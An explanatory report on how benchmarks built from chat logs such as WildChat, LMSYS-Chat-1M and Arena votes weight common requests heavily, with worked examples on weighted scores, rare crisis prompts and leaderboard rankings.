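# How benchmarks built from chat logs and scraped text can skew toward common requests

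## How the choice of prompts decides a benchmark score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An evaluator collects or writes a set of prompts (the questions and instructions given to the model), runs the model on all of them, grades each response and reports an average. Developers use the average to judge whether a new model improves on the last one, and buyers use it to choose between models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some "phenomenon" of interest. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the reference exactly.

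Some evaluators take a benchmark's prompts from chat logs, which are stored records of conversations between users and a chatbot. Others scrape them, collecting text automatically from public web pages or code repositories, pay experts to write them, or have another language model generate them. Logs and scraped text contain each kind of request in whatever proportion people happened to produce it, whereas people writing prompts for a benchmark can choose the proportions. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), for instance, uses 1,250 prompt-response pairs whose prompts were written by trained annotators to cover four categories of harm at four levels of severity. The paper warns that such a set cannot be used to estimate how common harm is in natural traffic.

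A review by Bean and colleagues gives some evidence of how carefully benchmark builders choose prompts. They started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used GPT-4o mini to screen out irrelevant articles and divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers, who accepted 445. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper. Builders wrote new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks, reused existing benchmarks in 42.6% and generated items with language models in 31.2% (many did more than one of these).

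According to the review's recommendations, 27% of benchmarks used convenience sampling, meaning that the builders took items from whatever dataset was easy to get. The true share may be 39.3%, because in the results section 12.3% relied on convenience sampling alone and "another 27.0%" combined it with other methods. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks. These figures depend on readers' judgment, and agreement was moderate on the 46 articles that two people coded (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also covers only conference papers, so it misses the tests that AI companies build and run without peer review. Convenience sampling does not prove that a score is wrong, but it means that nobody picked the mix of items with the conclusion in mind. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use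 numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it predicts little about problems with larger numbers.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A test of behaviour measures what the system tends to do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls its propensity. The two can differ, since a model may be able to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line but fail to do so in two conversations out of five. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that measured propensities such as risk aversion predict differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities.

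A capability benchmark can reasonably include many hard problems, since few people read its score as a rate in ordinary use. But people do tend to read behavioural results as rates ("the model does this in 2% of conversations"), and such a figure has no meaning until someone specifies which conversations.

### The score as a weighted average

Sort the prompts of a benchmark into types of request. Let w_k be the share of prompts that belong to type k, and s_k the model's average score on that type. The benchmark score is then

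S = Σ w_k × s_k

where the shares add up to 1. The s_k describe the model. The w_k describe the test set, and whoever assembled it fixed them, deliberately or not. The full list of shares is the prompt distribution. The target distribution is the mix of requests about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion. If the two differ, S is generally the answer to some other question, except in the lucky case where the differences cancel or the model does equally well on everything.

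Here is an invented example with two models and three types of request.

| Type of request | Share of prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 90% | 95 | 93 |
| Data analysis | 9% | 70 | 85 |
| Personal crisis | 1% | 60 | 95 |
| Score with these shares | | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| Score with equal shares | | 75 | 91 |

Model A's score is 0.90 × 95 + 0.09 × 70 + 0.01 × 60 = 92.4, a tenth of a point higher than B's, even though A fails 40% of the crisis prompts and B fails 5%. Everyday requests contribute 85.5 of A's points and crisis prompts contribute 0.6, so A would still score 91.8 if it failed every crisis prompt. Raising the share of crisis prompts from 1% to 1.3%, at the expense of everyday ones, would put B ahead.

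With equal shares, B wins by 91 to 75. Equal shares aren't a neutral choice, though, because they depend on how someone divided the requests into types. If the everyday requests are split into nine types (emails, recipes, homework and so on) and all the scores stay the same, B's lead under equal weighting shrinks from 16 points to about 3.

The gap between the scores of models A and B is Σ w_k × (s_k of A − s_k of B), where w_k is the weight given to request type k and s_k is a model's score on that type. If one model is better at every type of request, no choice of weights can reverse the order. Weights can decide the winner only when each model is better at something, and how often they do is an empirical matter. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. It weighted the subjects equally, then by number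 of questions, then with 23 quantitative and scientific subjects counted double. The models' scores changed, but their ranking stayed the same.

A larger experiment found the opposite. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) pooled questions from dozens of existing benchmarks and drew test sets of 1,000 from the pool in four ways: at random, by subject quota, and in the proportions of each of two well-known benchmarks. Each draw was repeated 100 times, and 15 models with downloadable weights were compared. The average model's accuracy varied by 3.4 percentage points between the four mixes in English and by 5 points in Korean. In 29.5% of all model pairs, the order on science questions was the reverse of the order on art and sports questions. A difference of a few points is enough to reorder neighbouring models on a leaderboard, but hardly enough to make a weak model look strong.

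Those were mostly questions of knowledge and reasoning, and behaviour can vary much more from one type of request to the next. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists thirteen categories of sensitive request and the share of responses in each that broke no content rule. For the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model, the figures run from 27% on signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to 93% on extremism. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its models handled badly, which partly explains the low scores. Still, with scores this far apart, an average over the categories would depend at least as much on how they were weighted as on the model. The addendum reports each category separately, so readers can apply their own weights and see that the October update improved twelve of the thirteen scores and slightly lowered the one for extremism, from 93.3% to 92.5%.

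### How few rare requests a random sample holds

One could answer that the crisis score is there for anyone who cares to look it up. Often it hardly exists. A random sample of 1,000 prompts from the mix above contains about 10 crisis prompts. Suppose a model handles all ten well. If its true failure rate on such prompts is f, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in ten is (1 − f)^10. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

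f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model passes all ten crisis prompts, an evaluator can rule out only failure rates above about 26% with 95% confidence. A model that fails one crisis prompt in five would still pass all ten about 11% of the time. For n prompts without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30 or so. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, an evaluator needs roughly 300 crisis prompts without a failure, which requires a random sample of about 30,000 prompts if 1% of them are crisis prompts.

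OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company cautions that both are hard to measure and that the estimates may change materially. At a rate of 0.05%, a random sample of 1,000 messages contains an average of 0.5 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. About six in ten such samples contain none, so a benchmark built from one of them can't measure how well a model responds to these messages.

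A larger sample solves this problem but does not ensure that the prompts are representative. The bound holds only if the ten prompts are a fair draw from the crisis messages that users will send. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point that a clean result on a safety test provides no information about deployment without an assumption linking the test prompts to deployment. Ordinary error bars do not solve this problem either. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which has wider error bars. But "similar" means similar to the questions already in the benchmark. If crises make up 1% of those questions, they also make up 1% of the wider population, and the error bars around the average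 reflect chance variation in sampling from that population.

### Three sources of skew

A log can misrepresent the target distribution for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A chat log contains only requests from people who used that chatbot under its recording terms. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives the similar example of data from smartphone apps, which under-represent older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. When some users or requests are more likely than others to be recorded, statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. More data from the same source does not reduce it, so the evaluator has to collect requests from other people, or at least know who is missing.

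The mix of prompts also depends on how often people ask for each thing. Even a log of every conversation of every user on Earth, with no selection bias, would contain far more requests for recipes than suicidal crises, because people ask for recipes far more often. Suresh and Guttag note that a model trained on a perfectly faithful sample can still serve a group making up 5% of the population poorly, and the same arithmetic applies to testing. Here, a common request is one that is frequent in the source of the prompts, and a rare request is one so infrequent that a random sample of ordinary size holds few or none. An evaluator who worries about rare requests must collect more of them than their share by drawing a chosen number from each type (stratified sampling), and can restore the true proportions afterwards by reweighting.

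Finally, a chat log leaves out tasks that its users could not yet ask for. Conversations recorded before chatbots could browse the web or run code contain no agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with such tools. Suresh and Guttag compare this to using data from Boston thirty years ago, which would poorly describe the city's present population. Someone has to write prompts for the newer tasks, because reweighting multiplies a measured score by a new share, and these tasks have no measured score. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) accordingly allows reweighting toward a stated target population only for "supported cells", the kinds of task for which data exist.

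### Three targets for a score

Whether a log's proportions count as skewed at all depends on the target. If an evaluator wants to know about typical use, frequency weights are exactly right. Pick a request at random from production traffic, the conversations that a released model has with its users. The chance that the model handles it well is the share of each type times the success rate on that type, added up, which is S. On this measure model A really is a shade better than model B, and equal weights would mislead by treating personal crises as a third of everything people ask. (A difference of 0.1 would not show up in a test of 1,000 prompts, where the margin of error on each score is more than a point and a half.)

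Some failures do more harm than others. If w_k is the share of requests that are of type k, f_k the failure rate on that type, and c_k the harm from one failure, then the expected harm per request is Σ w_k × c_k × f_k, which depends on severity as well as frequency. A plain average of successes amounts to setting every c_k to 1. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson et al., 2022) lists this among the assumptions that researchers make, often without saying so, when they treat accuracy as a guide to whether a model is fit for use. Its example is a vision system that may miss a pedestrian on the sidewalk or one crossing the road, two errors that an average counts the same. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI agents, contrasting a result returned in the wrong format with the deletion of a production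 database.

Suppose that a failed crisis response in the invented example does 100 times as much harm as any other failure. Over 1,000 requests, model A then causes 472 units of harm and model B about 127. The weight of 100 is made up, and there is no agreed scale for weighting such failures, but B does less harm than A at any weight above about 1.3.

A measure of worst-case behaviour ignores how common each type of request is. The simplest is the model's lowest score on any type, which is 60 for A and 85 for B. Weighting by frequency would be misleading against an attacker, who chooses the prompt and has no reason to choose a common one. OpenAI's tests for sensitive conversations are closer to a worst-case measure, because the company selects examples that are likely to draw out a bad response. It states that the error rates do not represent average traffic. After one update, the rate of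 non-compliant responses in the hard mental-health conversations fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of about 89%, while OpenAI estimates a cut of 65% in production traffic.

A softer version of the worst-case score averages over the worst few percent of prompts. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used three language models as judges to score eleven models' responses to 901 socially sensitive prompts, then compared each model's mean risk with its mean over the worst 5%, about 45 prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower mean risk than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a higher mean over the worst 5% (3.78 against 3.50). The paper emphasizes such divergences, but this is the only pair that changes places between the two rankings. One likely reason is that all 901 prompts are sensitive, so there are no everyday requests to dominate the mean as they do in the example of models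 A and B.

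## Who and what is in the public chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Companies that run chatbots seldom publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers who want real prompts often turn to two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, each with about a million conversations when first released. For both, a research team paid for the computing, and in exchange visitors let the team publish what they typed, an arrangement that explains much of what the logs contain.

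### Free access without an account

For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors could use them for free without an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then separately confirm that the team could publish their data. The chatbots recorded 1,054,528 conversations from April 9, 2023 to May 1, 2024. The team set aside 14,743 for a benchmark called WildBench and released the rest after using automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details. The conversations came from 204,736 internet (IP) addresses, a rough count of users.

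WildChat's free chatbot was most useful to people who could not get the same access from OpenAI. ChatGPT's free version did not include GPT-4 at the time, and OpenAI did not serve Russia or China, which account for 15.6% and 10% of WildChat by location, compared with 21.6% for the United States. Zhao and colleagues add that Hugging Face draws people from the IT community, that links on Reddit brought in members of particular forums, and that anonymity may attract users who want to write things they would avoid on a service with a login. The consent screens presumably deterred other people, such as those with questions about a confidential contract or a private medical worry.

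A turn is one user message and its reply. In WildChat, 53% of turns are in English, 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. About 59% of conversations have only one turn, and 3.7% have more than ten. In a sample of 1,000 conversations labeled by a topic classifier, 61.9% of the English ones opened with a request for writing help or creative writing, followed by analysis (13.6%), coding (6.7%), factual questions (6.3%) and mathematics (6.1%). The share for coding is lower than one would expect from people who work in IT.

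At least one of two automatic toxicity filters flagged 10.5% of user turns, and both flagged 3.7%. OpenAI's filter alone flagged 6.05%, and 88.5% of those turns were sexual. Part of this comes from 211 users who together sent 3,903 copies of one jailbreak (a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training) that asks for interactive erotic fiction.

### A site for trying out new models

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from their own website. Visitors could talk to a single model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones in a game-like format called Chatbot Arena. Between April and August 2023, the site offered 25 models, free and without registration, and users consented by accepting the terms of use. The team tried to remove conversations with identifying details but deliberately kept duplicates and unsafe content.

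To keep visitors interested, the team regularly published leaderboards of popular models. These appealed to people who wanted to test the latest models, and Zheng and colleagues state that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers with that interest. Almost half of the conversations (49%) were with Vicuna-13B, an open model that the site offered by default, and only 0.7% were with GPT-4. People who needed to finish a task had little reason to use Vicuna instead of ChatGPT.

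Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) write in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that people used the LMSYS site to evaluate models and WildChat for daily tasks. They describe the LMSYS conversations as shorter, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, and WildChat's instructions as more complex. This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because they treat every LMSYS conversation as a comparison of two models, while the dataset also includes ordinary chats with one. The two datasets do differ greatly in message length.

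| | WildChat, first release | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Turns per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Average user message, in tokens (word pieces) | 296 | 70 |
| Turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| Turns in Chinese or Russian | 25% | 5% |
| User turns flagged by OpenAI's filter | 6.1% | 3.1% |

These figures come from Zhao and colleagues, who processed both logs the same way, except that they checked only 1,000 LMSYS examples for toxicity. A minority of very long messages raises WildChat's average length.

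Zheng and colleagues sorted the prompts from 100,000 English LMSYS conversations into 20 clusters by topic. Most of the questions were about coding and software, which filled five clusters, and three other clusters covered unsafe topics. Two more contained so many near-copies of a single template that the team suspected someone had submitted them in batches with a script.

OpenAI's filter flagged 54,427 conversations, or about 5%. Of those, 62% were flagged for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the full dataset would include about one flagged for self-harm. That conversation may not come from a person in distress, because the category also covers stories that depict self-harm.

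The mix of requests also varied with the model. Users wrote flagged messages in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, but in only 5% with GPT-4 and 3% with Llama-2-13B-chat. Perhaps users had learned which model would comply, or a few heavy users happened to settle on one. Either way, evaluators who sample from different models' conversations get different mixes of prompts, even though all the conversations came through the same website.

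### Machine-written prompts in the later WildChat

The WildChat team kept its chatbots online and later released WildChat-4.8M, which includes conversations up to July 31, 2025. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) noticed huge spikes in its daily conversations after September 2024 and traced them to prompts that looked like the output of software. They called a conversation "templated" if at least 100 conversations in the dataset began with the same 500 characters. Conversations from 774 such templates make up 39% of the dataset, and those from the ten most frequent templates make up more than 15%.

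The most frequent template, with 200,698 copies, is an instruction to play a character called Zexy in a group chat for the game Blockman Go. Others are requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney, describe films in Russian, decide whether a text is a job advertisement, or translate recipes into French. Developers seem to have connected their own programs to the free chatbots, which saved them from paying for OpenAI's API.

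Statistics in *SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) for a version with 3.2 million conversations are consistent with this. The average user message had grown from 296 tokens to 1,993, and the average conversation had shrunk from 2.54 turns to 1.61.

Hicke and Tomlinson discarded all conversations from September 2024 onward, because removing only the templated ones cut the spikes by more than half but still left an implausible number of users. To exclude shared networks, they also dropped IP addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. These two limits removed 3,099 of 1.8 million addresses and 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

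If a benchmark builder skips these steps, a random sample of 1,000 conversations from the full release will contain about 390 templated ones, about 63 of which open with the same instructions to Zexy. Requests from software are real uses of a language model, and a company that sells access to developers may well want to test them. But their proportions here depend on which few developers found the free service, and they represent conversations with people very poorly.

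### Comparisons with Microsoft's and OpenAI's users

The WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M papers both warn that the people in their logs were unusual users. Measuring how unusual they were requires records from a service with a broader public. Hicke and Tomlinson had access to conversations with the Bing search engine's chatbot, Copilot. They sampled 11,905 people who appeared to have started using it between April and September 2024, with the same number of people for each number of active days. They had GPT-4o-mini label every conversation by subject and purpose, then labelled WildChat in the same way. The table gives the average share of each subject among people active on ten days or fewer.

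| Subject | Bing Copilot | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Health and medicine | 6.5% | 4.7% |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| Home and car | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |

People also used the two services for different purposes. Simple fact lookups fell from 62% to 49% of Copilot conversations over the study period, and from 32% to 17% in WildChat, where requests to generate text rose from 23% to 55%. WildChat's mix of subjects was closer to that of Copilot's most active users (active on 26 days or more) than to that of its least active. On a measure where 0 means an identical mix, the distances were 0.19 and 0.28.

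Copilot is also a skewed baseline. People who open a chatbot beside a search box will tend to look things up, and the Copilot data cover only the English-language interface. ChatGPT would be a fairer comparison, because WildChat ran on ChatGPT's models.

OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) classified messages by topic, by whether they concerned work, and by what the user wanted. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same categories to 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australian addresses and compared the results with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Work accounted for 61.1% of the Australian WildChat conversations, against 37.3% in OpenAI's figures. The gap was wider for "doing", which means asking the model to produce something such as a text or a program, at 74.8% against 39.8%. "Asking", which covers questions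 and requests for advice, made up 13.9% against 42.1%. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health tips, made up 14.7% against 28.8%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that these differences may reflect a local, task-oriented way of using ChatGPT, but they caution that the two datasets differ in source, period and users. Their samples from other countries suggest that WildChat is at least part of the cause. They labelled 8,000 WildChat conversations from each of four more countries and found work shares of 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51% for the United States, 53% for Canada and 83.8% for China, all above OpenAI's worldwide figure of 37.3%. A difference specific to Australian users would not explain why the British and American shares are also higher.

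Templated prompts may also have skewed the results of the Australian study, which used WildChat through July 2025, with no cutoff in September 2024. The share of "self-expression", a category that includes chitchat, role play and personal reflection, stayed mostly below 10% through 2024 and then climbed to 60% in June 2025. Ma and colleagues consider whether users were growing more comfortable with the system. The rise could also have come from software. It began soon after the surge of templated prompts, the most frequent template is a chatty character, and the study's "greetings and chitchat" conversations average 1.05 turns. Nobody has separated the two explanations for the Australian data.

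### Chats that people donated or shared

WildChat's users knew in advance that strangers might read their conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by collecting conversations that had already happened. European data protection law lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds on them. The team recruited 300 ChatGPT users in the United States and four European countries through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and paid them to request their chat histories and share them. The resulting collection, InVivoGPT, holds 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026.

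Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so they were committed users. For a fair comparison, the team looked for WildChat users who met the same conditions, found 837 among 2.6 million, and randomly sampled 300 of them.

The two groups had held similar numbers of conversations, but the donated conversations averaged 6 turns and 16.6 hours, compared with 2.6 turns and 0.4 hours for the other group. People return to a ChatGPT conversation days later, which raises the average duration. The donors' most frequent topics were health (10.1%), finance (9.4%), role play (6.4%) and mental health (5.7%). Donors revealed personal data in 35% of conversations.

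Karnam and colleagues did not apply their topic labels to WildChat, so the topic shares can't be compared exactly. The difference in conversation length is harder to dismiss, because it holds between two groups of heavy users. It also matters for testing, because a model that gives good advice in its first reply may give worse advice after a long conversation about someone's illness, and WildChat has few such conversations. Donation also has a selection bias. People with something shameful in their chat history can turn down the payment for donating it, and people who use ChatGPT twice a month were not eligible.

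Yan and colleagues used a third method to build their dataset, ShareChat. They searched the Internet Archive for public links that users of ChatGPT and its competitors had created to share conversations. ShareChat contains 142,808 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Of these, 72% came from ChatGPT and the rest from Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude (only 946 from Claude). English accounts for 61.8% and Japanese for 18%.

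Here users do the selecting after the conversation, when they decide which chats are worth showing to someone. The shared chats average 4.62 turns, more than WildChat's. They are also cleaner, with OpenAI's filter flagging 2.9% of user messages, less than half of WildChat's rate.

Across the five platforms in ShareChat, an average of 39.6% of requests were for information. The figure was 34.2% for ChatGPT and 63.3% for Perplexity, which markets itself as an answer engine, so the mix of requests depends on the product even when the collection method is the same. Yan and colleagues conclude that neither ShareChat nor WildChat is a ground truth and recommend using them together. This helps where their biases are opposite, as with explicit content, but it still leaves out conversations that people would neither have under observation nor post online, which must include many personal crises.

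### What a prompt loses outside its chat

Even a perfectly representative list of prompts omits the information about users that chatbots can draw on. ChatGPT can use stored memories of earlier conversations and Gemini can use the user's search history, but evaluators normally send prompts without any information about the user. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) measured the difference with 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant pasted 13 prompts into their own logged-in chatbot and copied the answers back. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, two came from MMLU and two from ETHICS, a benchmark of basic moral judgement. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through the API, without any user information.

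The users' chatbots gave more varied recommendations than the models without a user on all nine questions. When asked to suggest companies, the models without a user named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in the users' own chats. On one of the two MMLU questions, both from college medicine, all four possible answers appeared across the users' chats.

The researchers had picked four benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently, and four are too few to produce a score. So they also ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users, each represented by a WildChat conversation history placed before the question. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with these histories that it had not given in ten runs without them. The figure was 25% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores with histories were consistently lower than any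 of its scores without them. A single model's scores varied by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

Personal memory may not have caused the whole difference in the 800-user study, because chat products also add their own instructions and tools. The cause matters less to someone who wants to predict what users will see. WildChat's chatbots had no accounts and therefore no memory, so replaying a prompt with the earlier turns of its conversation loses little of the original context. But that context included nothing from the user's previous conversations, which is no longer the case for regular users of ChatGPT or Gemini.

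### Whose requests are common

A random sample of a chat log counts every conversation once, so a person with 5,000 conversations has 5,000 times the influence of a person with one. In *AI FICTION IN THE WILD*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to find requests for fiction, including role play and erotica, among 573,453 English conversations in WildChat's first release, and checked its labels against their own reading of 300 conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the conversations, but only 7.1% when they limited each user to one conversation. Within the fiction conversations, 2% of users produced more than 80%. Some of these users asked for slight variations of the same story for months.

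Fiction's weight in a benchmark score is therefore 0.34 if the evaluator counts conversations and 0.071 if the evaluator counts people. Both are valid, since the first reflects the load on the service and the second reflects what a typical visitor wants. But only the second supports a claim about what people commonly ask, and only for people who found a free chatbot on a site for developers. The per-person figure is also approximate, because the team had to guess which addresses belonged to the same person.

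Compared with the general public's use of chatbots, WildChat contains more fiction and erotica, more programming, and more requests for finished text. Its later release also adds hundreds of thousands of prompts sent by a few pieces of software. LMSYS-Chat-1M is skewed further toward code and toward prompts that people wrote to see what a model would do. Both datasets have too few quick factual questions, household and travel problems, requests for practical guidance, and long conversations about health or money in which users share a lot about themselves. Because both are plain-text records, they also leave out the files, search results and tool use that commercial chatbots now handle.

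The common requests in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are those common among enthusiasts, heavy users and, in WildChat's case, people whom OpenAI did not serve. Sampling directly from these logs is reasonable for an evaluator whose product has similar users. For a mass-market product, the same sample gives most of its weight to the wrong requests.

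## How frequent prompt types shape the Arena leaderboard

Part of LMSYS-Chat-1M came from Chatbot Arena, the game in which visitors compared two anonymous models. The game has since grown into a company and a widely watched ranking, first called LMArena and, since January 2026, Arena. On November 22, 2026, its main text list ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026). Because visitors write the prompts, they also determine how much each kind of request counts in the ranking.

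### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor picks the better answer, calls a tie or rejects both, and Arena then reveals the models' names. The visitor can continue the conversation with two newly drawn models and vote again. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model i beats model j is

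P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Gemini 4 Carbon led the November list with 1,527, and Muse Spark 1.2 was fifteenth with 1,493. By the formula, this 34-point gap means the leader would win about 55% of their battles, excluding ties.

The formula has no term for the subject of the prompt. The best-fitting ratings make each model's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, counting wins on code, recipes and everything else together. A rating therefore behaves much like the weighted average in the first section, with each prompt type weighted by its share of the votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena has given less weight to battles between frequently paired models since July 2025, so that models with few votes get a fair comparison. This adjustment corrects for how often the site shows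 each model but doesn't change the mix of prompts.

In a hypothetical example, a model wins half its battles against evenly matched opponents, and its developer then raises its win rate on one type of prompt to 80%. If that type accounts for 2% of votes, the overall win rate rises by 0.6 percentage points and the rating by about 4. If it accounts for 30%, the win rate rises by 9 points and the rating by about 63, nearly twice the gap between first and fifteenth place in November.

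Developers thus have a reason to train for whatever Arena's visitors ask most, and some of them know it well. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that the two providers with the most access had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data. (The paper's main complaint concerns private testing, since one company tried 27 unreleased variants before publishing a single model.)

### What the visitors ask

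*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by the Arena's founders, describes the site's prompts as "accurately reflecting real-world LLM applications". In *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), Jung, Lee and colleagues examined the prompts behind 135,634 votes on 53 models, using public data that LMArena collected from April to July 2025.

The researchers first had GPT-5 mini write a short English description of each prompt, so that prompts would be grouped by subject rather than by shared words. An embedding model converted the descriptions into lists of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorted these into 400 clusters. They chose 400 as a compromise, because using more clusters would make each one more specific but leave it with fewer votes. GPT-5.2 then arranged the clusters into categories, and the researchers corrected the results by hand, moving 13% of the clusters. The final version has 53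 categories under eight broad headings.

About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development, around six times the share among Bing Copilot's light users. The share on Arena also seems to be growing. In a talk about the 2024 paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues counted 280,000 coding votes out of 1.5 million, or 19%, and in November 2026 Arena's list for software and IT services used 33% of all text votes. Part of the increase may come from differences in how the two categories are defined.

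The mix of languages is unusual too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which uses the same public release, lists the four most common as English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Polish prompts therefore outnumber Spanish ones, which few companies with a worldwide product would expect.

Over 1,000 prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there". Voters named a winner on 79% of them, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset, although the two answers to a greeting often barely differed. Jung and colleagues consider these choices arbitrary, though some voters may have preferred a warmer hello. Another 205 prompts asked, in slightly different words, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a question that users share as a test of new models.

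Greetings and strawberry questions together make up only about 1% of the votes, and Arena's official ranking probably includes fewer of them. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024) describes a first filter that kept at most 25 copies of each of the most common prompts and removed 8.6% of votes. A stricter version from July 2025 discards about 10%, but it counts identical prompts, so a reworded strawberry question can get through.

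Even a few leftover votes could matter at the top. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes changed the first-placed model on Chatbot Arena. The leader's margin was therefore tiny, but this is a worst case because the method searches for the most influential votes. Removing the same number at random would rarely change the leader.

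### How much the order changes from one category to another

Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each category and compared each ranking with the overall one. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation exceeded 0.93 for applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. The lowest values were 0.76 for simple queries and quick facts, 0.70 for web frontends (the visible part of a website), and 0.60 for data processing and analysis.

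None of the eight Claude models in the dataset made the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. The largest deviation for a single model was in mathematics, where minimax-m1, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked first despite ranking 19th overall. It won 138 mathematics battles and lost 30.

Some of this reshuffling must be chance. An average category has about 2,560 votes. Each vote compares two of the 53 models, and more than a quarter of votes are ties, so a typical model has about 70 decisive votes per category. Its win rate there has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is much larger than the gap between neighboring models on the overall list. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) ranked ten models in ten categories of prompt and also found differences between categories. But even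 in its baseline ranking, which ignores categories, most models had wide confidence intervals and many differences between models were not statistically meaningful.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for minimax-m1, whose win rate in mathematics was more than 8 standard errors away from its win rate elsewhere. With 53 models and 53 categories there are 2,809 such comparisons, and the largest deviation by chance alone would be around 3.5 standard errors. Chance is also unlikely to explain the Claude result, because three models from one developer moved in the same direction. The reason they did is less certain. Jung and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to explain why the winning answers won, and the explanations it produced cited Claude's precision with structured data, but a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any vote.

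Another weakness is that the study used win rates, smoothed for small samples and excluding ties, instead of Arena's Bradley–Terry ratings. Unlike those ratings, win rates don't adjust for the strength of a model's opponents, so a model that happened to face weak opponents in one category will look like a specialist in it.

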